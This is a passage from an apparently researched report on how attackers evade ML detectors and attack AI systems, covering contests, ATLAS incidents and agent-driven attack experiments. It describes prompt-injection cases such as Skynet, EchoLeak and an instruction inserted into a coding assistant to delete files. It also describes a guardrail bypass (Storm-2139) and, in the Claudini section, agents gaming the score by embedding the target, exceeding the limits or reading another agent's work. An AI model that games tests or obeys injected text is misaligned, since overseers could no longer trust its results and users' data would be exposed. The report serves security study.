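### Counting queries and counting hours

Researchers usually compare attacks by the number of queries they use, and Kaspersky's solution used the fewest, about half as many as Reeves's. But Reeves had a working attack 30 days earlier, and a criminal would presumably value an extra month of successful phishing more than saving 288 queries.

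Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a cost estimate should include human time and expertise. In simple form,

cost = (queries × price per query) + (hours × value of an hour)

Suppose a query costs one cent and an hour of an expert's time costs $50. Kaspersky's team used 9,662 fewer queries than the fourth-placed team, which would save about $97. If that took more than two extra hours of expert work, their attack cost more overall. If each query instead cost $1, for instance because the attacker had to keep opening new accounts, the saving would pay for 193 hours.

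The contest records don't show how many hours each team worked. Apruzzese and colleagues say the winners took eight times as long as Reeves, counting two people for 42 days against one person for 12, but those figures give a ratio of seven. The figures are also in calendar days, not working hours. Kaspersky's team say they entered after seeing a rival's score of 343, which would mean they did nearly all the work in the last two days. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this because the team had made a submission on day 31. The organisers logged submissions but not queries, so there is no record of what the team did in between.

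The argument therefore works better as a criticism of query counts than as proof that expert manual work is cheap. The problem it criticises is real. In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues said that of 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. In an online discussion that they reprint, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the antivirus company Sophos, made the related point that the expensive part is building a tool that can produce many different attacks with no obvious mark in common, rather than optimising an adversarial example.

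It can still be hard to query a large service repeatedly. Facebook's first layer of defence against spam looks for automated activity, so it can stop an attacker who sends many queries in a short time. An attacker whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer caught it, and learns less from each query than an MLSEC contestant, who received a probability.

### An e-mail assistant as the target

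Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025, tested prompt injection against a simulated e-mail assistant. Contestants wrote an e-mail to an imaginary user and succeeded if the assistant, on reading it, took an action the user hadn't requested, such as sending a message. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) describes 40 levels, each combining a scenario, one of two language models and a defence. The defences included marking incoming text as data, using a classifier or a second language model to spot attacks, and monitoring the assistant's internal states. Some levels combined all of them.

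Contestants knew which defence they faced, and could submit e-mails by hand or with a program, subject to a rate limit. They earned points for each level solved, with bonuses for solving it early or when few others had, which encouraged them to keep trying. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) reports 370,724 submissions from 224 teams, an average of about 1,650 each. In the 2020 MLSEC, where the number of queries was used to break ties, the detectors checked samples only 5,654 times in total. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), the research paper on the contest, reports that fewer than 1% of the LLMail-Inject submissions succeeded from start to finish.

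The winner, who worked alone, solved 36 levels by starting with short prompts and gradually building them up. A team of five from the security company Trend Micro also solved 36, and credited its early lead to its experience building prompt-injection detectors. Another lone contestant solved 35 and said the contest didn't require extensive knowledge or reading. Expertise seems to have mattered less here than in the malware track, presumably because anyone can write an e-mail, and mistakes in an e-mail can't make it crash as they can a program.

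One of the winning methods used a language model to automate the attack, so not all of this was handwork. The two target models date from 2024, so the success rate is a poor guide to current assistants. Newer contests use stronger targets. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists several rounds of a public prompt-injection contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with government institutes and major AI companies between late 2025 and August 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that the organisers of one such contest kept 2,679 of the attacks to test other models, but published only some of those that had worked on open-weight models.

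### Manual and automated attempts

The best comparison of manual and automated attacks comes from Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking language models. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Their team at Dreadnode, which runs Crucible, includes Landers and Pearce, who had copied Proofpoint's spam filter.

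Users who automated some or all of their attempts at a challenge eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. The success rate was 76.9% with full automation and 63.1% with a mix of automated and manual attempts. But users automated attempts in only about 5% of cases, and manual solutions were sometimes about five times faster, mainly on challenges that needed a creative idea.

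The difference in success rates probably exaggerates the benefit of automation. Someone who writes a script has already decided to persist, and may be more skilled. Mulla and colleagues also sorted sessions partly by size, labelling those with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated. A visitor who tried twice and left would therefore count as a manual failure. Some bias may run in the other direction, if people turned to scripts only after failing by hand on the hardest challenges. Crucible also gave users sample code for connecting a program to each challenge, which saved them work that an attacker would normally have to do.

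### How the rules shaped the results

The preference for simple methods in MLSEC came partly from its rules. After the organisers introduced the tie-break in 2020, contestants submitted more slowly and seemed more cautious. Kaspersky's phishing team considered training a surrogate but decided it would take too many queries. Without the tie-break, the team might have automated the attack and spent less of their own time on it. The malware result is harder to explain by the rules, because Kaspersky's gradient attack in that contest failed for reasons unrelated to the number of queries.

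The organisers also influenced the choice of tools more directly by recommending unused imports, which the 2020 winners added, and digital signatures, which the runner-up used. The winners had another advantage because they had built one of the detectors they had to fool. They also tested their files in a private sandbox, as the Federal University of Paraná team explain, and the contest's figures don't include those tests.

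Contestants had to make each phishing page match the original screenshot exactly, which made the task harder than real phishing. Real phishers don't need an exact match, and the pages caught by one company's live detector often just had a blurred or cropped logo. The task was easier in another way, because the phishing models examined only a page's code, and Kaspersky's team point out that real products don't rely on that alone.

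Contestants also value their time differently from criminals. Mosquera, who came second in both malware tracks, describes his entry in *amsqr at MLSEC-2021* as a personal challenge in his free time. The 2020 runner-up, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, entered to learn about machine learning. LLMail-Inject's top prize was $4,000, which is poor pay for weeks of skilled work. People who enjoy the puzzle may spend far longer on it than people who need a profit, so the contests are better evidence of what determined volunteers can do than of what criminals would find worthwhile. AI agents that do the work cheaply could make more of these attacks worthwhile to criminals.

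The entrants may also be unrepresentative because MLSEC gave prizes only to people who published their methods (CUJO AI, *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2021 Calls for Researchers and Practitioners*, 2021). Anyone who planned to use or sell a method would have had good reason to stay away. Reeves finished third in the phishing track but received second prize, presumably because the team above him hadn't published.

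## What criminals have been recorded using

Unlike MLSEC's prizewinners, criminals don't publish their methods, so researchers mostly learn about them from whoever caught the criminals, such as a security company, an investigator or a firm that goes to court.

### The claim that real attackers don't compute gradients

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues argue that actual attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning, and that this is why security staff haven't prioritised defences against adversarial examples. The paper grew out of a July 2022 research seminar where people from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess".

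Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. According to their slides, they found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved gradients. Such incidents could have gone unnoticed or unreported, so the researchers also asked a security company for data from a phishing detector in daily use.

The detector used deep learning to recognise phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, it was uncertain about some 9,000 pages. Their scores fell close to the boundary between phishing and harmless, and experts had to check them by hand. Most turned out to be unlike anything in the training data. The researchers then looked more closely at a small number of the others, and Apruzzese and colleagues have published screenshots of 100 of these evasive pages. MITRE lists what the phishers had done:

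| Change to the page | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Obscured login form | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages must have combined more than one change. A phisher can make any of these changes in an ordinary image or web editor without knowing anything about the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues note that the techniques are decades old.

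A phishing page altered to evade a detector is useless if visitors notice something is wrong. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed 126 people real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector, and some of the pages fooled most participants. Phishers whose victims overlook a blurred logo don't need gradient software to make changes too small to see.

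### How much the 100 pages can prove

If gradient software had produced 3% of the evasive pages, the chance that a random sample of 100 would include none of them is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if the researchers' sample was random, the true share is unlikely to be much above 3%. But if the true share was 1%, more than a third of such samples would include none of these pages.

A bigger problem is that experts saw only the pages the detector was uncertain about. Gradient software can push a page's score so far past the boundary that the detector confidently classifies the page as harmless, and no expert would then look at it. Such a page would be among the uncertain ones only if the software had stopped as soon as the verdict changed, or if the attack had partly failed. Studying the 9,000 pages can therefore reveal clumsy attacks but would probably miss very successful ones.

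It is also hard to distinguish evasion from carelessness. A logo may be blurry because a phisher wanted to confuse a detector, or because the phisher enlarged a small image. Apruzzese and colleagues are more cautious in their 2023 talk than in their title, answering the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

### A larger collection of phishing sites

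Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, studied many more pages. They started with 15.7 million addresses reported between July 2021 and July 2023 to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, which pools reports from banks, security companies and internet providers. Their software could open 6.1 million of them. They grouped similar screenshots, removed error pages and took at most 1,000 pages from each group, which left about 451,000 pages imitating 270 brands.

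They ran these pages through seven detectors that compare a page's appearance with that of known brands. The detectors did considerably worse than in their inventors' tests. The detector that appeared to work best caught 78% of the phishing pages but also flagged 93% of legitimate ones.

The researchers then examined 6,000 of the failures by hand. Some pages exploited the way a detector works, for example by leaving out the login form it looks for. Others had no logo, so a logo detector had nothing to compare. Many changes were simple, such as a different colour or the word "facebook" in capitals and another font.

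Some phishing logos and pages also resembled harmless ones in the numbers that a model uses to represent images. A gradient attack would aim for this similarity, but a poorly copied logo might produce it by accident, and a screenshot doesn't show which happened. The phishers may also never have encountered these seven detectors. Some failures occurred without any evasion, because companies had redesigned their logos and the detectors were still comparing pages with the old ones.

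Ji and colleagues also made their own altered logos, using both visible changes and white-box attacks. Both kinds seriously weakened the logo detectors, and the white-box attacks transferred from one detector to another. A phisher with a suitable surrogate model could therefore use gradient-based attacks, but much simpler changes would also work.

This collection is also incomplete, because the researchers kept only groups with more than 20 similar screenshots, which covered over 90% of the pages they had opened. That probably excluded any careful criminal who made a dozen pages for one victim.

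### E-mails that passed every filter

Studying messages that got through every filter can help correct for the bias towards attacks that a detector noticed. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) examines such messages, collected from five companies over ten months. The messages had passed every layer of security, but the recipients recognised and reported them. The paper describes sophisticated evasion as increasingly common. However, sophisticated evasion need not involve calculations about a model, and the collection leaves out messages that also fooled their recipients.

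A filter or an AI assistant may read text in an e-mail that the recipient can't see. ATLAS contains nine cases in which someone disguised text meant for an AI model, for instance by making it white on a white background or setting the font size to zero. All nine appear to be the work of researchers, so for now they are better evidence that hidden instructions can work than that criminals are using them. In one case, EchoLeak, an e-mail could make Microsoft's Copilot send out confidential data even if the recipient never opened the e-mail. MITRE says there is no evidence that anyone exploited it before Microsoft fixed it.

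### Getting past face verification

The records of fraud against face verification are more detailed. Banks and government offices often ask a new customer to take a live video of their face, and software compares it with an identity document or a stored photograph. The software may also check for signs of life, such as blinking, so that a printed photograph won't pass.

In the tax fraud that cost more than $77 million, the criminals bought personal details and high-definition photographs of their victims on an online black market and used them to register accounts in the tax system. They then obtained software that turned the photographs into videos with effects such as blinking. They bought cheap customised phones and a virtual camera application, which gives other programs a prepared video instead of the camera's picture. The face recognition service accepted these videos as live, and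 the criminals used the accounts to send invoices to supposed clients.

Unlike a model fooled by a typical adversarial example, this one correctly matched a realistic picture of the right face. But it wrongly treated the picture as coming from a camera with a live person in front of it. The criminals didn't need to know how the model compared faces, and a model that compared them more accurately might have made no difference.

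A later product, ProKYC, combined these steps. In MITRE's account, a criminal paid for it and used it to make a false identity document and a matching video, and then to replace the live camera feed. The target was a financial service such as a cryptocurrency exchange. MITRE's list of steps does not include the name of an exchange or an amount, so the case is better evidence that a ready-made tool exists than of the scale of such fraud.

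Researchers have achieved the same result with separate programs, including a face-swapping application, free broadcasting software and a virtual camera that worked on an unmodified phone. These programs are generic tools, or at least have many innocent uses, so people who buy ProKYC are presumably paying for convenience.

Some fraudsters have used even simpler tools. One man applied for unemployment benefits in California under stolen identities, using fake driving licences that showed him in various wigs. The verification company ID.me matched his selfies to the licences. He made at least 180 false claims. The state approved dozens of them, and he received at least $3.4 million.

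### A failed prompt injection and a poisoning case

Companies increasingly use language models to help analyse suspicious files, and at least one malware author has tried to exploit this. In 2025, the security company Check Point described a malicious program called Skynet, which contained a message meant to persuade any AI model examining the program not to report it as malware. The message didn't work on any of the models Check Point tested.

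Other parts of Skynet were unfinished too. It tried to collect files, including a private key used to log in to other computers, and set up a connection that could have sent them off the machine, but it only printed what it found to the screen. It also checked for signs that it was running in a sandbox, a much older way of evading analysis. The prompt injection may have been an experiment that took its author a few minutes, so its failure is weak evidence of what a persistent attacker could achieve.

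In another case, someone downloaded metame, a public program that rewrites executable files into different versions, and applied it to a sample of a common type of ransomware. They then uploaded the results to a shared malware-scanning platform. Several antivirus companies began to classify the files as that ransomware, although most of the files wouldn't run. In MITRE's view, this poisoned the detectors' training data. The person's motive is unclear. Metame does nothing specific to machine learning, but it was useful here because antivirus companies learn from files that strangers upload.

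### Storm-2139

The fullest record of people building a tool to attack an AI service comes from Microsoft's civil case against a group it calls Storm-2139. The details below are Microsoft's allegations. Microsoft was the target of the attack and had an interest in showing that the group deliberately broke into a well-protected service.

Microsoft alleges that the group collected Microsoft customers' login keys that had been left exposed in public sources. A key lets a program use a paid service in the customer's name, and the customer gets the bill. The group used the keys to enter accounts on Azure OpenAI, which gives Microsoft's business customers access to image generators and other models.

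One of the group's tools was de3u, a purpose-built program that let people request images from the service without authorisation and helped them get past its guardrails. The group also ran a reverse proxy, a server that passes messages between users and a service. It forwarded users' requests with a stolen key, so they didn't need an account. Microsoft says the proxy was a modified copy of an open-source program, with versions for several cloud services.

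Microsoft divides the people involved into creators, who developed the tools; providers, who modified and supplied them; and users, who generated the images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. A user of de3u needed no technical skill beyond operating the program.

This division of labour makes it harder to say whether attackers build tools or obtain them. In Storm-2139, the creators built one program and adapted another, and everyone else obtained those programs. MITRE lists the case under developing tools, which describes what the creators did, but if most of the people involved were users, the typical member obtained a tool.

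The case also combines an attack on an AI system with ordinary theft. The group got access with stolen keys, and stealing them did not require deceiving a model. The group had to manipulate an AI system only to get past the guardrails, and MITRE's description of how they did it mentions neither gradients nor a surrogate model. Microsoft's lawsuit raises the question of when someone is legally responsible for a tool that others use.

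### Stolen and resold access to models

MITRE describes another group that, like Storm-2139, misused AI accounts. The group broke into cloud systems through an old flaw in Laravel, a common framework for building websites, and found login details there. It used a public program to check which AI services the stolen details could open. It then set up OAI Reverse Proxy, another public program, which would have let it sell access to other criminals. This could cost a victim thousands of dollars a day.

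Buyers of stolen accounts can use a model without paying full price or giving their names. Some may want to attack the model's guardrails, but others may just want cheaper access. The number of stolen accounts for sale is therefore a poor measure of how many people attack models.

Businesses can also pay intermediaries for access. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying the abilities of its model Claude. Anthropic says they used commercial proxy services and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send more than 16 million queries, then trained their own models on the answers. MITRE classes this as an incident, though breaking a company's terms of use is not necessarily a crime.

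The accusation suggests that someone with money can get around limits on queries by spreading them across many accounts. Sixteen million queries divided among 24,000 accounts is fewer than 700 each, so each account could look like a busy customer. The total is 160 times the number of test messages that Lowd and Meek thought reasonable for a large spam operation. The accused mainly needed to obtain access, because collecting a model's answers and training another model on them is routine work for an AI company.

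### Crimes that use AI without attacking it

News reports about "criminal AI" often group tools for attacking models with models that help people commit ordinary crimes. A program that writes phishing e-mails is the second kind, even if it is sold on the same forum as a program for defeating a face check. Its purpose is to fool the recipient, though its e-mails may also get past a spam filter.

APT28, a hacking group linked to Russia, posed as a government ministry and sent malware called LAMEHUG from a hijacked official e-mail account. Once on a victim's computer, LAMEHUG sent requests to Qwen, a public language model, which wrote commands for collecting files. Another piece of malware, SesameOp, used an OpenAI service to pass messages between its operators and infected computers. In both cases the attackers used an AI service for a task that ordinary software could have done, and the victims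 were the owners of the infected computers.

Jia, of the security company ReliaQuest, reports that criminals mostly add AI to their existing methods to save time and make their results more convincing. ReliaQuest based this on its work for clients and its research into dark-web forums, and found uses in phishing, malware, identity fraud and persuasion. A security company mainly sees crimes its clients report, and forum posts show what people discuss or advertise, which may differ from what they do. Even so, the observation fits the recorded cases, in which AI usually makes an older crime easier to commit.

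ProKYC belongs in both groups because it uses a generative model to make a fake face and then presents the face to another model. Attackers have also targeted the software around a model. In 2025, someone published a free program that let AI agents send e-mail through the mail service Postmark, waited until people were using it, and then released a version that secretly copied every e-mail to him. The agents worked as intended, and he didn't have to mislead them.

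An attacker calling himself lkmanka58 combined a break-in with a prompt injection. He used a badly configured login token to insert code into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant. The code started the assistant with instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Getting into Amazon's release was the difficult part, since the prompt was a few sentences long.

### Counting the ATLAS cases

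MITRE's data for July 2026 includes 21 cases in which someone obtained or developed a capability, out of 68 in all. Going by MITRE's labels and descriptions, seven are incidents and 14 are exercises:

| ATLAS heading | Incidents | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain Capabilities | 4 | 3 |
| Develop Capabilities | 3 | 12 |
| Either heading | 7 | 14 |

One exercise appears under both headings because a researcher used ChatGPT to build a hostile website. Two other cases, involving a malicious programming notebook and a website that manipulated Bing Chat, are counted as exercises because they seem to be demonstrations, although MITRE refers to an "adversary" or an "attacker". If both were real crimes, the totals would be nine and 12.

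The seven incidents involved very different tools:

| Incident | Main tool | Source of the tool | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered ransomware samples | metame | Public code | Malware detectors' training data |
| Tax fraud | Photo animation and a virtual camera | Obtained | Face recognition |
| Resold AI accounts | Key checker and reverse proxy | Public code | Accounts for AI services |
| ProKYC | Identity fraud kit | Bought | Face verification |
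| Skynet | Prompt injection in malware | Written | AI malware analysis |
| Postmark | Altered e-mail program | Modified copy | E-mails sent by AI agents |
| Storm-2139 | de3u and a reverse proxy | Written and modified | Accounts and guardrails |

In five of the seven cases, the attackers tried to mislead a model, corrupt its training data or defeat its guardrails. The people who resold AI accounts and the person who copied Postmark users' e-mails exploited only the software around a model.

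Five of the 12 exercises under Develop Capabilities have the narrower label for building an adversarial attack on AI, and none of the incidents do. Two are Skylight's attack on Cylance and Kaspersky researchers' attack on their own detector. In a third, researchers tried to disguise the internet addresses that networks of infected computers use to stay in touch. Inserting a single piece of text into each address cut the detection rate to below 25% for all 16 groups of addresses they tested. The other two involved backdoors, one in models taken from phone apps and one in the templates that come with downloadable language models.

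The apparent contrast between researchers who build tools and criminals who obtain them is partly a result of how people discover and record attacks. Researchers get credit for new methods, so they have little reason to write up an attack that used a downloaded program. Investigators also find public tools easier to recognise than private ones. MITRE applies the headings unevenly too. Storm-2139 appears only under developing tools, although its proxy was a modified copy, and LAMEHUG appears under neither heading, although someone must have written it.

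*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) criticises how researchers use such cases. It reviews examples from ATLAS and from well-known papers that claim to be practical. In some, the attack wouldn't have served a real attacker's purpose. In others, academics attacked a real product without malice, and it isn't clear who else would want to. This is a fair reason not to count exercises as evidence of crime, but an attack that isn't useful to criminals now may become useful later. For example, researchers demonstrated prompt injection in e-mail assistants before many companies had connected such assistants to anything valuable.

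### Attacks that nobody records

An attack enters the public record only if someone notices it, works out how it was done and decides to publish. Each step makes some tools more likely to be recorded than others. Face fraud leaves a victim with a tax bill or a false account in their name, so people eventually look into it. They are less likely to investigate a spam message that gets through a filter, because it usually does no more than annoy the recipient.

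Working out which method an attacker used is harder still. A block of odd data at the end of a malware file might come from gradient software, random trial and error, or a packer. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, the Google study of Gmail, considers a random search that might produce a file that looks no different from the gradient attack's. To be sure, an investigator would probably need the attacker's computer, with its surrogate model or attack code.

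Companies may also keep quiet about a successful attack, since publishing the details would embarrass them and might help others repeat it. Microsoft was suing Storm-2139 and wanted to deter others, so it had reason to speak publicly. A bank that lost money to a face-swapping program might refund its customer without disclosing the attack. The known cases therefore overrepresent attacks that involved a public tool, a large loss or a victim who wanted publicity.

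### Whether the 2022 finding still holds

No case in ATLAS contradicts it so far. Eight of the 68 cases involve altering an input by calculation, with full access to the model, through queries or by transfer from a surrogate. All eight are exercises, and in one of them the researchers only said that such an attack would be possible. In May 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy still cited the 2022 paper for the point that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but they did not add a new search for counterexamples.

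The newer incidents are also a weaker test of the claim than one might expect from their number. Many involve language models, which an attacker can manipulate in plain words, or stolen accounts, for which gradients are useless. These incidents confirm that attackers choose methods that take little effort, but they provide little evidence about attacks on malware and spam detectors, where gradient software has worked well in the laboratory. For those systems, the best field evidence is still the 2022 phishing data and the sites that Ji and colleagues collected up to July 2023.

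No criminal has been publicly caught computing gradients, but that doesn't establish that "real attackers don't compute gradients". The claim is plausible for phishing, where many crude changes work and the detector is hard to query. It is less certain for malware, because an attacker can test antivirus products in private, as Skylight did, and reuse the same software on thousands of files.

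## Experiments in which AI agents write the attacks

An AI *agent* is a language model that can run programs, read the results and decide what to do next. A spammer could have an agent write a message, send it to a test account, and reword it whenever it landed in the junk folder. Alternatively, the agent could write a program that searches for wording that gets past the spam filter, like the one Lowd and Meek built without an agent. That program would be a tool the spammer could run on thousands of messages without needing the agent again.

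OpenAI built an internal system called GPT-Red that sends a prompt injection to one of the company's own models, reads the response and adjusts the next attempt, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026).

Some tests involve both. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) gave language models 70 challenges from Crucible, the practice website described earlier. The models had to write code to interact with each target and couldn't see inside it, but in a prompt-injection challenge the code presumably did little more than deliver the right words. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 of the challenges at least once in ten tries. The leading models succeeded in about half of their attempts at prompt injection but did much worse at model inversion, which means working out a model's training data from its answers and usually takes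 substantial programming.

### Breaking published defences

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break defences against adversarial examples, a task that security researchers write papers about. The agent received a defence's source code and 1,000 images, and had to write a program that altered the images, within a fixed limit, so that the defended model misclassified them. The defence counted as broken if the model's accuracy fell below half its normal level.

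To find defences, the researchers began with more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them down to 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another. Most of the code wouldn't run even after a few hours of work, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. The researchers also took 24 defences from a Google self-study course, whose makers had rewritten published defences to be short and easy to analyse.

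| Attacker | Simplified defences broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The first two rows date from March 2025, and the other two come from the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented at a conference that July. The 13% is a little uncertain because the March paper also gives this result as 6 out of 51 and as 9 out of 51.

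The simplified defences used the same ideas as the research ones, so the gap must come mostly from the code. The agent worked in four steps. First, it had to get the defended model to accept an image and return an answer. Second, it had to make the whole calculation differentiable, so that it had a gradient to follow. Third, it tried the one-step fast gradient sign method, and fourth, the many-step PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first step for 31 of the 51 research defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11, so half of its 40 failures came at the first step, before it had a working model to attack.

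The agents had particular trouble with old software. None of them broke any of the sixteen defences that used the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning framework. They kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Giving them the paper that described the defence didn't help, since they usually got stuck before the paper's ideas became relevant.

Other failures had more to do with the attack itself. Some defences process an image in ways that have no useful gradient, so the agent has to find a substitute. In one case it wrote its own gradient, which ran without errors but had nothing to do with how the model worked. Pintor and colleagues found similar silent failures in attacks written by people.

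Oddly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than its predecessor on research code but worse on the exercises, where the score fell from 75% to 54%. That is a difference of only five defences out of 24, so some of it may be chance. Even so, a test made of tidy exercises would have been a poor guide to how well these agents handled real code.

These scores are outdated. The models are all from 2024 or 2025, and many of their mistakes were ordinary programming mistakes, which later coding agents make less often. The attempts already cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, which matters if, as Apruzzese and colleagues argue, human time is a large part of an attack's cost.

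### Agents that improve attack algorithms

In AutoAdvExBench, the agents only had to apply known attacks to new code. In *Claudini*, published in March 2026 and revised in November, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues asked whether agents could produce better attacks.

The agent started with a library of 33 published attack methods and a script that tested any attack on a language model. The agent wrote a new method, ran the script, looked at the score and wrote another version. In the main run, Claude Opus 4.6 did this 124 times. The script gave every version the same amount of computation so that the agent couldn't improve its score just by letting the attack run for longer.

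Each attack had to find a string of tokens that would make the model produce a particular random sequence of tokens, which it would almost never write by itself. Many older attacks include tricks to get a chatbot to comply with a forbidden request, such as making it start its reply with "Sure". These tricks don't help with random output, so the researchers removed most of them and compared only how well each method searched. Older methods that rely on them may work better in practice than they did in this comparison.

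The score was the loss, which for a target of n tokens is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

where p₁ is the probability that the model assigns to the first target token after reading the attack string, p₂ is the probability of the second token once the first is in place, and so on. Here the attacker wants a low loss, whereas the spammer in the earlier example wanted a high one. If the model were certain to write the whole target, the loss would be zero.

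A loss of L means that the model gives each target token an average probability of e⁻ᴸ (a geometric mean), which is about 12% for a loss of 2.12 and 89% for a loss of 0.12. The difference grows with the length of the target, because the model has to get every token right. For a ten-token target, the chance of producing the whole sequence would be about one in 1.6 billion with the first loss and 30% with the second.

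### Comparison with tuned older methods

An agent might beat an older method only because nobody had chosen good settings for the older method. To check this, Panfilov and colleagues tuned 25 of the older methods with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings automatically, using 100 trials for each. Optuna could change a method's numerical settings but not its code.

The best tuned method reached a loss of 1.70 on the targets used for development, compared with 0.12 for Claude's best version. On new targets, the losses were 2.45 and 0.26. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well as Claude. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat the tuned methods by a smaller margin, and GLM-5.1, another Chinese model, did worse than the best tuned method.

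The researchers also tested the finished methods on several language models, always with new random targets. Neither Llama-3-8B nor Gemma-2-2B was used to develop the methods. The two middle columns give the best result any older method achieved on each model.

| Model under attack | Best older method, untuned | Best older method, tuned | Claude's best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.04 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
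| Llama-3-8B | 2.15 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.93 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.41 | 3.05 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.27 | 0.87 | 1.41 |

Claude's version was far better on Qwen-2.5-7B, the model used to develop it, and clearly better on Llama-3-8B. An older method beat it on two of the other three models. This comparison is slightly unfair to Claude's version, because the best older method differs for almost every model and an attacker wouldn't know in advance which to pick. Averaged over all five models, Claude's version had a loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best single older method.

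A harder test used Meta-SecAlign-70B, a language model trained to ignore prompt injections. The best methods from Claude and Kimi succeeded in all 50 cases, GPT-5.5's in 92%, and the best tuned older method in 82%. No agent had practised on this model or on prompt injection. The attacker's goal was easy, though, because the model only had to print one fixed word rather than do something harmful. Panfilov and colleagues reported only 56% for the best older method in their earlier abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, so the agents' lead is smaller than it first seemed. The agents also improved on older methods for getting forbidden requests past a safety filter.

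### What the library of older attacks contributed

In a separate experiment, Panfilov and colleagues gave the agents only GCG, the gradient attack that the Google team adapted for Gmail, instead of all 33 methods in the library. The table gives the lowest loss that each agent reached on the development targets. It leaves out a version by GPT-5.5 that scored 0.09 by exploiting a loophole in the test.

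| Agent | With GCG only | With 33 methods | Average probability of each target token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.12 | 0.12 | 12%, rising to 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.03 | 1.06 | 0.2%, rising to 35% |

Both agents did much better with the full library. Without it, Claude didn't match the 1.70 that Optuna had reached by tuning only the settings of an older method, and GPT-5.5 did worse than the tuned methods. With the library, Claude beat 1.70 by a wide margin and GPT-5.5 beat the tuned methods.

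Claude still achieved a good deal with GCG alone. The original GCG has a loss of about 7.6 on new targets for the same model, so Claude had either found large improvements itself or remembered them. Both agents had probably read papers about many of the missing methods during training. If so, the experiment mostly measured the value of having working code to run and modify, which is what matters for decisions about releasing code, rather than the value of knowing that a method exists.

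The exact numbers are only a rough guide, because the experiment covered just two agents and the losses come from targets that the agents could practise on. On new targets, GPT-5.5's loss rose from 1.06 to 2.10, which is only slightly better than the best tuned method. During the run with GCG alone, GPT-5.5 found a Claude run on the same computer, read Claude's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped GPT-5.5's run and restarted it from a point before this happened.

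### Recombination and cheating

Most of the agents' progress came from combining parts of published methods. Claude's best version combined two of them, one that starts with blends of many tokens and gradually narrows each to a single token, and another that adjusts the gradient as it passes through the model. Claude then tried dozens of settings for the combination. GPT-5.5 put several methods into one program and switched between them as the loss fell.

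The agents' few new ideas were mainly ways to escape when a search got stuck, such as returning to the best point so far and changing a few tokens at random. Panfilov and colleagues say they saw no fundamentally new algorithm. They think their experimental setup may be partly responsible, because the agents could only test complete attacks, while a human researcher would stop halfway, look at what was going wrong and try something small. They regard the results as a lower limit on what agents can do. That seems right, although the easy combinations may run out.

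Agents also found ways to improve the score without improving the attack. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found that the attack string was longer than the target, so it put the target in the string for the model to repeat. That version scored 0.09, but it did worse than the tuned older methods against Meta-SecAlign. In another run, Claude ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions, then started making the string longer than the rules allowed and reusing its best earlier string as a starting point, which got around the limit on computation. The researchers caught this because they checked the results on new targets. An attacker who left an agent unsupervised might end up with a tool that scored well but didn't work.

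### Rewriting an attack for one defence

In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on Claudini, used an agent to adapt an attack to their own defence. The defence reduces the influence of untrusted text, such as a web page, on the parts of a language model that follow instructions. They gave GPT-5.6-Sol one of Claudini's best methods and had it write 50 new versions, testing each on the same six cases. The agent could read everything, including the defence's internal values, but couldn't change the test.

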